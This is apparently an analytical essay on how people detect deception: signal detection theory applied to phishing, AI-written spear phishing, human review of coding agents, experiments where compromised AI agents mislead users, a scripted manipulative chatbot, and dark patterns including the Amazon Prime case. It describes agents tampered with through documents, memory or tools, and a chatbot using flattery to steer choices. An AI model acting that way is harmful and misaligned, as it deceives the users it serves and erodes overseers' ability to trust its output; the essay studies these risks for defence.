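Some of these misses are what a perfectly rational judge would accept. Signal detection theory measures the evidence against an email by how many times likelier its appearance would be if it were phishing than if it were genuine. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the judge does best to reject an email only when that ratio is above

β = (1 − p) / p

where p is the base rate. When half of all emails are phishing, β is 1, and the judge should reject anything that looks more like phishing than like real mail. When 1% are phishing, β is 99. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the judge should divide β by 20.

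The share of bad emails that the ideal judge catches is then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ reverses the z of the first section, turning a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. (This assumes two bell curves of equal width, one for good emails and one for bad.) For a d′ of 1.5 and a base rate of 1%, the sum in brackets is 0.75 − 3.06, or −2.31, and the hit rate is about 1%. The table gives the results for the same judge in other conditions.

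| Share of emails that are bad | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Bad emails caught | Good emails rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 43% | 5% |
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 20 | 5 | 38% | 3.5% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. If accepting a phishing email is as bad as rejecting a genuine one, and 1% of emails are phishing, the best policy is to accept nearly everything, because almost any email that looks a little odd is genuine. The two errors are not equally bad for a company that could lose all its files to one click. But an employee who rejects a genuine email suffers the delay personally, while most of the harm from a missed phishing email falls on the company. Employees who set their threshold by the consequences for themselves will let through more than the company would like, even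 if they are thinking clearly.

In experiments, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not as far as they should according to the formula, a pattern known in textbooks as "sluggish beta". So when bad items are rare, people catch more of them than an ideal judge with the same stakes would, but also reject more good items.

The best evidence on the effects of rarity comes from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare instead of present about half the time, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not change significantly. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share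 of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professional screeners or radiologists. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects and journals may not have published weaker results.

People also look less thoroughly when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, their eyes rest on fewer objects in each image. They may therefore miss some targets without ever looking at them.

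Telling people after each image whether they were right made the shift in threshold larger. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches them to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues think that laboratory studies with such feedback may exaggerate the problem for jobs where people seldom get it. In some experiments without feedback, people shifted the other way, broadening their idea of what belonged to a category as its members became rarer.

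### Suspicion or skill

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) applied signal detection theory to phishing. Online participants were asked either whether an email was phishing or what they would do with it. They chose cautious actions, but were so poor at telling phishing emails from genuine ones that they remained vulnerable. Those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat an email as genuine, as the formula for β predicts. The formula also implies that knowing the base rate should change people's decisions, but telling participants the base rate made no clear difference to how well they did.

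Training could make people better at spotting phishing or only more suspicious. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately. They tested people on a set of emails that was 20% phishing, trained them, and tested them again on a similar set. The training emails were 25%, 50% or 75% phishing. During training, some people learned only whether each answer was right, while others also received detailed feedback. Detailed feedback led to higher d′, a measure of how well people tell phishing from legitimate emails. The share of phishing in training affected how readily people called later emails phishing.

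By this account, a course with many examples of phishing mostly makes people more suspicious, while explanations help them tell phishing from legitimate email. Explanations hardly helped in the workplace trials, but that doesn't contradict this account, because employees closed most of the lessons without reading them.

Researchers who study fake news have had the same argument. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn manipulation techniques by spreading invented stories, and afterwards they rate fake headlines as less reliable. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of this game and a similar one, *Go Viral!*. When the true and fake headlines were comparable, players became more inclined to call any headline false, including true ones, but no better at telling the two apart.

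Supporters of the games have responded with new data. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that discrimination improved when the games included exercises with feedback, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' phishing experiment. Simchon and colleagues later pooled many more experiments on such training, including videos as well as games, and found that it improved discrimination on average. The reanalysis still shows why a drop in trust in fake items proves little unless researchers also measure trust in real ones.

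Making people more suspicious can be worthwhile even if their skill doesn't improve. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) concluded that changing people's response bias would bring a greater net benefit against phishing than raising their d′. Whether that holds elsewhere depends on the stakes. The judge in the last row of the table reads 1,000 emails, 10 of them bad. If a frightening course raised this judge's hit rate from 38% to 77%, it would prevent about four misses and add about 190 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 48 times as much harm as a false alarm. This may well be true in phishing, where an employee can settle a false alarm with a short phone call.

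### Emails written for one person

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or small group. Barracuda Networks, a security company, found that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. If those figures are roughly right, the most dangerous emails are also the rarest. They have been rare partly because someone had to research each target and write each email, and language models can now do both.

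Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) ran a small early test of this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited until email programs accepted it | 12% |
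| One email by human experts, aimed at students and researchers | 54% |
| Individual emails researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on each of the higher figures is roughly 20 points either way. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person, so the tie doesn't show that the two wrote equally well. People who have signed up for marketing emails also have more reason than most to click. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now long out of date. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates and does not test newer models.

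Much stronger evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing training. Starting with only email addresses, the researchers' system searched the web for public information about each person and used it to write tailored emails. Generic phishing emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, compared with 10.0% for the system's emails and 24.2% for emails that people had tailored by hand.

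Generic emails had about the same click rate whether a person or a model wrote them. Fluent writing alone evidently helped the attacker little in this experiment, and the tailoring made the difference. Czybik and colleagues also describe a test by Bethany and colleagues with 9,129 recipients at a university, in which model-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation did as well as human-written ones.

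The 10.0% is probably a low estimate of what such an attack could achieve. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used only freely available models running on their own computers, took only the first few search results, and made little effort to refine the emails. Each email cost only about three cents. People with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often, so employees with little public information can't assume they are safe. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two members of the team work, recommends including personalised attacks in training, and also planning for the likelihood that some accounts will be compromised anyway.

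### Warning signs that expire

People often learn to look for visible signs of phishing, such as spelling mistakes, clumsy phrases and odd greetings. Each sign is useful only while it is more common in phishing emails than in genuine ones.

Suppose that 40% of phishing emails and 2% of genuine ones contain a spelling mistake. An employee who rejects every email with a mistake catches 40% of the phishing and wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine emails, which gives a d′ of 1.8. If attackers then use a language model to correct their spelling, and only 2% of phishing emails still contain mistakes, the same rule catches 2% of the phishing with no fewer false alarms. The employee's d′ falls to zero, even though they are as careful as before. They may even do worse than someone who never learned the rule, if a cleanly written email now reassures them. The padlock in the browser's address bar stopped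 being a useful sign of safety in a similar way, once nearly all phishing sites had one.

It is also doubtful that people use such signs much. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) worked with Walmart to test 26 signs of five types on more than 50,000 employees. Overall, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 people suggest that the type of sign made no difference to clicking, though individual signs within a type might still matter. Rozema and Davis did find more clicks on emails rated hard to detect, but that may be more because the emails fit the recipients' work than because they had few visible mistakes.

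Signs of phishing stay useful longer when attackers can't easily remove them. An attacker can correct the grammar of a fake invoice in seconds but has much more trouble intercepting a call to the supplier's real phone number. Checks like calling that number work even when the email looks perfect, but they take longer than looking for typos, and a busy employee won't call about every invoice.

Software can do some of the reading instead. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones, and it flagged 97% of the phishing and none of the genuine emails. In an initial test, models caught more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was, without raising more false alarms. The change in question seems to have made them better at telling phishing from genuine mail (a higher d′), not just more suspicious. But with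 only 18 genuine emails, the false-alarm rate is uncertain. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18. In an inbox with 1% phishing, that model would raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught.

### Reviewing a model that rarely fails

The formula for β applies to any kind of item, including changes written by a coding agent and reviewed by a person. Suppose one change in 100 has a serious fault, missing a fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reviewer's d′ is 1.5. At the best threshold, the reviewer catches 38% of the faults, as in the table. If a new version of the agent makes serious faults in only one change in 1,000, the reviewer catches only 3% of them at the new best threshold. Fewer faults get through than before, but only because the agent makes so many fewer.

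A real reviewer would probably adjust less than that, and so catch more faults but raise more false alarms. The company may want this. Keeping the old threshold would be right if a missed fault were about 200 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a payment system. But reviewers are unlikely to keep it if their manager complains about every delay. Their incentives would be closer to the company's if they could send a change back for a second look quickly and without blame.

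The company could also make faults seem less rare by occasionally giving the reviewer a batch of changes with many planted faults. Caruso and colleagues describe visual-search experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, kept people readier to report targets during the long stretches when they were rare. The batches would probably shift the reviewer's threshold without improving d′, so to build skill, the reviewer would also need a detailed explanation of each planted fault they missed. Confirming after every routine change that it was fine might do harm, since that kind of feedback taught people to expect nothing.

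These experiments mostly had people search pictures for an object they could recognize, and most compared targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images with targets that appeared in about half. Checking 300 lines of code for an unknown kind of flaw is a different task, and one serious failure in 10,000 outputs is far below the rates researchers have usually tested. The effect probably runs in the same direction when people check AI outputs, but its size may differ.

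The finding that visible signs stop working is a safer one to apply to AI outputs, because a sign helps only while it is more common in faulty answers than in good ones. If reviewers learn that faulty answers tend to have clumsy wording or references that look invented, and training on approval then removes those signs from the faulty answers, the reviewers' checklist stops working, as the advice about spelling did. Reviewers do have an advantage over phishing recipients, who get no notice when attackers change tactics. A company knows when it installs a new model, and can test the checklist against known faults from that version before anyone relies on it.

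The findings on tailoring are harder to apply to AI outputs. An email that mentions someone's current project is convincing because strangers don't usually know about it. A chatbot's answer fits the law student's question because the student has just typed in the facts, so the fit is no evidence that the answer is correct. The student might still take it as a sign of quality, but experiments that count clicks on unexpected emails can't show whether this happens.

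## Deceived by a trusted AI agent: an experiment with three kinds of warning

Unlike most phishing emails, an AI agent's work is something the user asked for, often from a tool that has done good work before. Anyone who can tamper with the agent can therefore reach the user through a tool the user trusts.

An experiment from February 2026 measured how often people notice that a trusted AI agent is deceiving them. The researchers built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform where people do realistic work with AI agents that the researchers have secretly compromised.

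### Three tasks and one warning each

The 303 participants each did three of nine tasks in about 40 minutes. The tasks included applying for a job with a cover letter the agent had written, choosing a job candidate, reviewing code and booking travel. The researchers had tampered with every agent through the documents it read, the information it remembered or the tools it used. An agent might therefore rank the wrong candidate first, misstate a price or pass on private information. Most participants were well educated, about half used language models every day, and 96% were at least moderately confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output.

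Each person got one kind of warning. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every response. The rest saw a dialog that stopped the task when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before going on. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and if so, what. They counted "unsure" as noticing.

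People reported noticing something odd in 8.6% of tasks with the disclaimer and 20.0% with the reminder. The alert interrupted them with a dialog about a suspicious result, yet they still reported something odd in only 25.0% of tasks. They described the tampering correctly in 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

Only 24% of those who got the disclaimer noticed it, so most of that group worked as though they had no warning. This fits what browser researchers found about the padlock and other signs that people can ignore.

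### Group sizes and false alarms

The HAT-Lab researchers describe balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people in their methods, but list groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their tables. The percentages fit the group sizes in the tables. Sixty people doing three tasks each would give 180 answers, and 25.0% of 180 is exactly 45. Among the 29 technical professionals who saw the reminder, the rate was 18.4%, which matches 16 out of 87 answers but no whole number of people out of 29.

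The percentages therefore count tasks rather than people. The gap between the disclaimer and the alert is too large to be chance, but the five-point gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance, since its margin of error is at least nine points either way. The uneven group sizes (183, 60 and 60) are also a reason to question how people were assigned.

A bigger problem is that every task included an attack, so nobody knows how often people would have called the agent's work odd without one. Suppose people with the disclaimer would have done so in 5% of clean tasks. Together with the 8.6%, that gives a d′ of about 0.3. If false alerts led people to call 17% of clean results odd, d′ with the alert would also be about 0.3, and the alert would have made people more suspicious but no better at spotting tampering.

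The correct descriptions are some evidence against that. Noticing was 16.4 percentage points higher with the alert than with the disclaimer, and correct descriptions were 14.5 points higher. General suspicion wouldn't help people describe the tampering, though the alert's wording might have.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from interrupting people. The alert appeared only with suspicious output, so it showed people where to look, while the disclaimer and the reminder appeared whether or not the output was suspicious. A dialog that interrupted people at random might have helped much less.

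### Easy and hard checks

The alert helped far more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed something odd, with disclaimer | Noticed something odd, with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |

The researchers attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A person can spot a wrong word by rereading a cover letter, but has to look up the real fare to check a quoted one. This is plausible, but only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people. The kind of tampering also varied along with the effort of checking. Only some of it left a visible flaw in the output, and a visible flaw is easier to notice as well as easier to check.

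Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the evidence people saw while using the same bank of scenarios. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoices.

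Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of approval prompt. The d′ in the table follows from the two approval rates.

| The prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
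| The user's instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

More evidence made people somewhat more suspicious, but it also made them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Spelling out the effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, seemed to save a few seconds. Its benefit over the plain log is uncertain, because only 20 people used each prompt. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, spelling out the effect didn't help, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

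Even the best prompt took twice as long as the short description. People may accept that for an occasional payment, but they are unlikely to accept it for the dozens of routine approvals in a coding session. Faster checking also has a risk. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

### Resisting without noticing

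HAT-Lab had no group without a warning, and it measured what people noticed rather than what they did. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) included such a group and measured behaviour, though it tested a manipulative chatbot rather than a compromised agent. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 messages, for instance by flattering them or describing one option much more warmly than another.

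A separate model monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, some participants saw a cartoon dog bark, along with a short question prompting them to reconsider. People without any warning chose the option the chatbot was pushing 71.7% of the time. With the dog, that fell to 53.7% if they could dismiss the question, and to 63.0% if they had to type a reply before continuing. The 63.0% did not differ significantly from either of the other figures, so the experiment doesn't show whether requiring a reply helps or hinders. Briefing people on manipulation beforehand made no significant difference.

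Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation, with or without the dog. They could flag any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time, although it was the most effective tactic. HAT-Lab may therefore not have measured all the benefit of its warnings, if they made people avoid a bad result without being able to say what was wrong with it.

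About a third of the dog's alerts came at messages the researchers hadn't scripted as manipulative. Warnings with that many errors can evidently still change decisions, at least for half an hour. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues counted only decisions in which the chatbot was pushing an option. People might have become just as reluctant to follow honest recommendations, in which case the warnings would again have made them more suspicious without making them better at recognizing manipulation.

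### Warnings that reassure

Among HAT-Lab participants who missed the tampering, those given the reminder or the alert were more likely to report a significant increase in trust. One IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warning as proof that someone was looking after the system. Similarly, in one of the phishing trials, many employees who had failed a test said the training page made them feel protected.

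This is worrying, because a warning that people don't act on may leave them worse off than no warning. But the comparison doesn't prove that the warnings raised trust. The alert helped more people notice the tampering, probably the more sceptical ones. Those who still missed it would then be more trusting than those who missed it with the disclaimer, even if the alert changed nobody's trust. Comparing the change in trust for everyone in each group would avoid this problem.

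Something similar may have happened in Yan's experiment, where people who set their own permission rules let through more unnecessary actions than people who judged every action. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had dealt with the risk. But they felt no more in control than the others, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment.

### Expertise and practice

Technical knowledge did not visibly protect people in HAT-Lab. With the disclaimer, technical professionals noticed something odd in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other people. The professionals also noticed slightly less often with the other warnings. The researchers suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the work and assume that the agent produced it properly.

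That may be right, but gaps this small could be due to chance. The researchers also steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the coding and medical tasks, so the two groups didn't face the same mix of attacks. On one coding task, none of the professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of other people, probably about three.

The researchers also describe a gap between awareness and action. People rated the tampering in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the sample questionnaire, which is for the cover-letter task, reveals the tampering at the start of the question about seriousness. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the rating shows what people thought once they knew, and is weak evidence of how aware they were while working.

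The claim that simulated attacks teach caution has a similar weakness. Of the people who noticed the tampering when shown the reminder or the alert, more than 90% said they would be more careful in future, but nobody tested them again. The researchers nevertheless propose using HAT-Lab as a flight simulator for security. Participants who said before the tasks that they often double-checked AI output were no better at noticing the tampering than the others (8.3% against 8.2%). There is little reason to expect promises of future caution to predict behaviour any better, and workplace trials of simulated phishing found small effects at best.

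### Whether email readers are more suspicious

The HAT-Lab researchers explain such low rates by contrasting agents with phishing. They argue that people approach email with some suspicion, but someone who has delegated a task to an agent is prepared to cooperate, so a general warning to be careful does little.

Research on phishing doesn't support the first half of this. For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020), Wash interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught. Even they became suspicious only partway through, when something in the email, usually a link with a request to act, made them think of phishing. For *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (Route Fifty, 2021), Wash also talked to people about fake emails. Nearly all of them had noticed several problems and felt uneasy. Genuine emails are often odd too, so the hard part was remembering that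 phishing exists.

In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails in a role play, and half of them were told that the study was about phishing. Those who were told took longer and were better at telling phishing from genuine email, but they were no more inclined to call emails phishing overall. This suggests that people are not usually on their guard when they read email, since otherwise telling them should have made little difference.

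So people trust by default in both settings, and delegation probably matters because it removes surprise. An unexpected request can make an email reader suspicious, but someone who has just asked an agent for a cover letter or a list of fares expects to receive one.

HAT-Lab can't show the effect of delegation, because nobody did the tasks without an agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared working with and without an agent, using 22 people and 16 websites that each had one manipulative design. Everyone used half of the websites alone. For the other half, they watched a recording of an agent at work and could stop the agent or reject its actions.

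People said they had noticed no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. That difference could be chance, but the interviews suggest a reason. Several people had looked only at whatever the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

Supervised agents nevertheless fell for fewer tricks than people working alone. They avoided 10 of the 16 designs more often, four equally often and two less often. This was partly because people stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. The agent's own caution probably helped too, since in an earlier test it had avoided 11 of the designs by itself and paused to ask the user about the other five. That caution could make up for what a supervisor missed, but people supervising a compromised agent wouldn't have that protection.

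### What carries over to other AI outputs

The poor result for the disclaimer should also apply to the small print under a chatbot's answers, because most people didn't notice the disclaimer, and this didn't depend on how the researchers had tampered with the agent.

The alert is harder to copy, because something has to detect the bad output first. The HAT-Lab researchers planted the errors themselves, and the model behind the barking dog could recognize flattery from the text alone. An alert about the law student's time limits would need a program that looks up the statute.

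The HAT-Lab researchers didn't filter out the attacks that people noticed, so errors that survive training on human approval may be harder to notice than those attacks. An alert would also help less if the student couldn't check the answer quickly.

Delegating a task to an agent makes quick checks harder. An accountant who doubts an invoice still has the email and can ring the supplier. If the accountant has asked an agent to compare 20 suppliers and recommend one, the evidence is on web pages that only the agent has read, and checking the recommendation means redoing much of the work. Showing each price next to a copy of the page it came from would make spot checks fast. A separate program should save those copies, because a compromised agent could make up the evidence as well as the recommendation.

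## Dark patterns and users who know about them

In 2019 the shopping app Romwe added insurance to orders by default, so customers who didn't want it had to notice it at checkout and remove it. A year earlier, Amazon shoppers had to click a link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" to decline a Prime subscription. Other apps let people open an account in seconds but give them no way to delete it.

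These are all dark patterns, a term Brignull coined in 2010, and researchers have since named dozens of varieties. Romwe's design is preselection, Amazon's link is confirmshaming, and the account that is easy to open and hard to close is a "roach motel". Nearly everyone who shops online has encountered dark patterns, and many people complain about them, so these designs are a good test of whether knowing about manipulation protects people from it.

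### How far a design can move people

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered representative samples of Americans an identity theft protection plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards.

Everyone in the first experiment got the same offer, but the screens differed. The control group could simply accept or decline. With the mild dark pattern, the choices were "Accept (recommended)" and "Other options", and people had to click the second before they could refuse. With the aggressive one, people who tried to refuse also had to read about identity theft and wait ten seconds before going on.

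| Design | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| No dark pattern | 11% |
| Mild | 26% |
| Aggressive | 42% |

People were randomly assigned to screens, so the screens must have caused the difference. At least 15 of every 100 people who saw the mild version accepted a plan they would have declined on a plain page. Surprisingly, when Luguri and Strahilevitz used dark patterns, about as many people accepted a more expensive plan as a cheaper one.

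The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one did not. A company that wants both sales and goodwill therefore has a reason to prefer mild designs, even though they gain about half as many extra customers as aggressive ones. Because mild designs draw few complaints, a company can't rely on complaints to find out that its pages mislead people.

Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones. Education may help people notice a subtle trick, though they don't need it to notice a ten-second wait.

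### What people fail to notice

Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, used 240 popular Android apps for ten minutes each and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them, with an average of 7.4 per app. They counted any design that seemed to benefit the app rather than the user, whatever its designers intended. This broad definition includes pop-ups asking for a rating, and probably far fewer than 95% of the apps were breaking any law.

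The researchers then showed 589 people 30-second videos of apps in use and asked after each video whether the app contained a malicious design. Each person saw two apps with a dark pattern, followed by a Lego app without one. For the apps with dark patterns, 55% of the answers were "no", 20% "not sure" and 25% "yes". Some of the "yes" answers were about something else. After seeing the design the researchers meant, participants said they had spotted it in only 19% of cases.

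Only 5% said "yes" to the Lego app, which had no dark patterns, so people weren't just guessing. Together with the 25% "yes" rate for the apps that did have them, that gives a d′ of about 1, and counting "not sure" as "yes" barely changes it. The estimate is rough because it rests on one clean app that always came last.

Romwe's insurance was the hardest design to spot and the most likely to cost a customer money. Only 14% of those who saw it said "yes". The researchers also missed dark patterns when they watched recordings alone, so they classified all the apps in pairs.

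Before being asked about malicious designs, only 7% of the participants who commented on an app mentioned anything like a dark pattern. They were watching a video rather than using the app, and someone paying for a dress might check the total more carefully. But they had been asked to evaluate the app and had nothing else to do.

### General awareness and specific recognition

People can miss a trick because they don't know that such tricks exist, or because they know but fail to recognize the one in front of them. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 people in the UK to separate these two causes. They first asked how far people agreed that online designs could influence them. Then they showed people ten interfaces, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each and asked them to describe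 anything manipulative. Finally, they explained the tricks and asked how likely people were to fall for each one.

Most people agreed that designs influenced them, but they worried more about others than about themselves. In the recognition task, 59% correctly described the trick in at least five of the nine interfaces. They did much better than participants in the app study, probably because they knew what to look for and had still images rather than videos.

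General awareness made almost no difference to how susceptible people thought they were, except that those who strongly agreed that designs influenced them rated themselves as more likely to fall for the tricks. People who recognized more of the specific designs rated themselves as slightly less susceptible. Someone who recognized seven designs instead of three gave a rating about 2.3 points lower on a scale from −18 to 18.

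This evidence comes from a survey in which nobody bought anything or gave away any data. People who did well at spotting tricks may have felt more confident about resisting them without being better at it. Even if spotting tricks does protect people, the benefit may be as small as it was in these ratings.

The second experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz compared different kinds of dark pattern, providing behavioural evidence to set beside the British survey.

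| Kind of design | Fully recognized by, in the survey | Effect on sign-ups, in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages, such as "selling fast" | 84% | None found |
| Shaming or loaded wording | 71% | Moderate |
| Hidden information with a trick question | 16% | Strong for each of the two |

The tricks that people recognized most often, such as countdown timers and guilt-tripping buttons, worked least well. One explanation is that recognizing a trick helps people resist it. Another is that crude tricks are both easy to spot and weak, in which case teaching people to spot subtler ones might not help. Either way, a course on spotting timers and guilt-tripping buttons would cover the tricks people least need help with. The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies used different people and pages, and an urgent message may work better when selling a hotel room than when selling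 identity protection.

### Helping users resist

Awareness might work better if people were actively trying to protect themselves. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested this with an imitation of Netflix, described in University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. More than 1,700 people signed up and made six privacy choices. The researchers told half to protect their privacy as much as possible and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some saw plain screens, while others saw designs that preselected the less private option, made the private one less visible, added extra clicks or kept asking people to reconsider.

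The dark patterns led people to give up more data in both halves. According to the University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive*, having the goal gave people some protection, but the designs remained highly effective. They affected people of all ages, incomes and education levels, which suggests that the advantage of education in the earlier experiment doesn't extend to every design.

This is stronger evidence than the survey because it measured what people chose. But the researchers gave people a goal rather than lessons in how the tricks worked, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching people about specific dark patterns is useless. (Two members of the team have also worked as expert witnesses in cases about dark patterns.)

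The app study includes a small test of something closer to education. The question after the first video alerted people to malicious designs, and they reported significantly more of them in the second. However, the second video came only a few minutes later, and the workplace phishing trials give little reason to expect the effect to last. People may also have become more suspicious rather than better at spotting malicious designs. The clean app always came third, so the study can't show how many people would have called it malicious before the question alerted them.

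Changing a page's design can affect people's choices more than trying to change the people who use it. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on the pop-ups that ask for permission to track people. In the first, with 228 people, most participants agreed to everything whether or not the pop-up had a dark pattern. Presumably they had learned to dismiss such pop-ups long before, so the dark patterns had little further effect.

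In the second experiment, the researchers used the same designs to favour privacy and called them "bright patterns". Preselecting the private option, or making the other one harder to reach, moved many people towards privacy. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning worked in much the same way. Neither made people better at judging the choice they faced, and the bright patterns would have steered someone who wanted personalized ads away from them.

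A browser extension could also highlight dark patterns as they appear. The barking cartoon dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested in 2026 did this for a manipulative chatbot, and fewer people then took the option the chatbot was pushing. A program could easily find a preselected box, but it would have more trouble with a notice that only two rooms are left, which is a dark pattern only if it is false. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues also caution that people soon get used to warnings, and an extension that found seven dark patterns in every app would interrupt people constantly.

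### The Amazon Prime case

The best-documented dispute over dark patterns concerns Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery and video, which costs $139 a year in the US. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the screens in detail and quotes internal documents, but it presents only the FTC's side, and the FTC chose the quotations.

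Shoppers who weren't members had to get past at least one offer of Prime before they could pay. On a typical page, a large orange button promised free two-day delivery, and clicking it started a free trial that turned into a paid subscription. To decline, shoppers had to click a small blue link on the other side. The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom.

Another version preselected the fastest delivery option, which came with a Prime trial. Shoppers who left it selected reached a final page whose total didn't include the subscription. On some pages, clicking the button enrolled people even if they then abandoned their order.

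Cancelling Prime was slower, because members had to get through four pages, at least six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon called the process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* mentions internal documents that leaked to Insider in 2022. Insider reported that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced the process. Amazon simplified it in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued.

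Amazon's staff knew that people were joining by accident. In a 2019 survey, some former members said they had cancelled because they never meant to join, though the number is redacted in the public copy of the complaint. A memo that year listed customers who "sign up without knowing they did" as a problem. One employee wrote to an executive that colleagues celebrated a new headline colour but "don't notice we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for".

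According to the FTC, executives decided at a June 2019 meeting to fix the problem only if they could do so without losing subscribers. In December 2020 they reversed changes that would have reduced accidental sign-ups. According to an internal memo, making enrolment clearer wasn't the "right approach" because it would cause a "shock" to business performance.

The case went to trial in September 2025, after the judge, John Chun, had ruled that Amazon broke the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Amazon settled on the second day of a jury trial expected to last a month, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. Fortune (2025) reported that about 35 million customers were due refunds of up to $51 each. The court order described in JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon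 Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) also requires Amazon to provide a simpler way to cancel.

According to the FTC, the $1 billion civil penalty was the largest ever for breaking one of its rules. But the agency said in its complaint that Prime subscription fees came to $25 billion a year, so Amazon's total bill equaled about five weeks of those fees.

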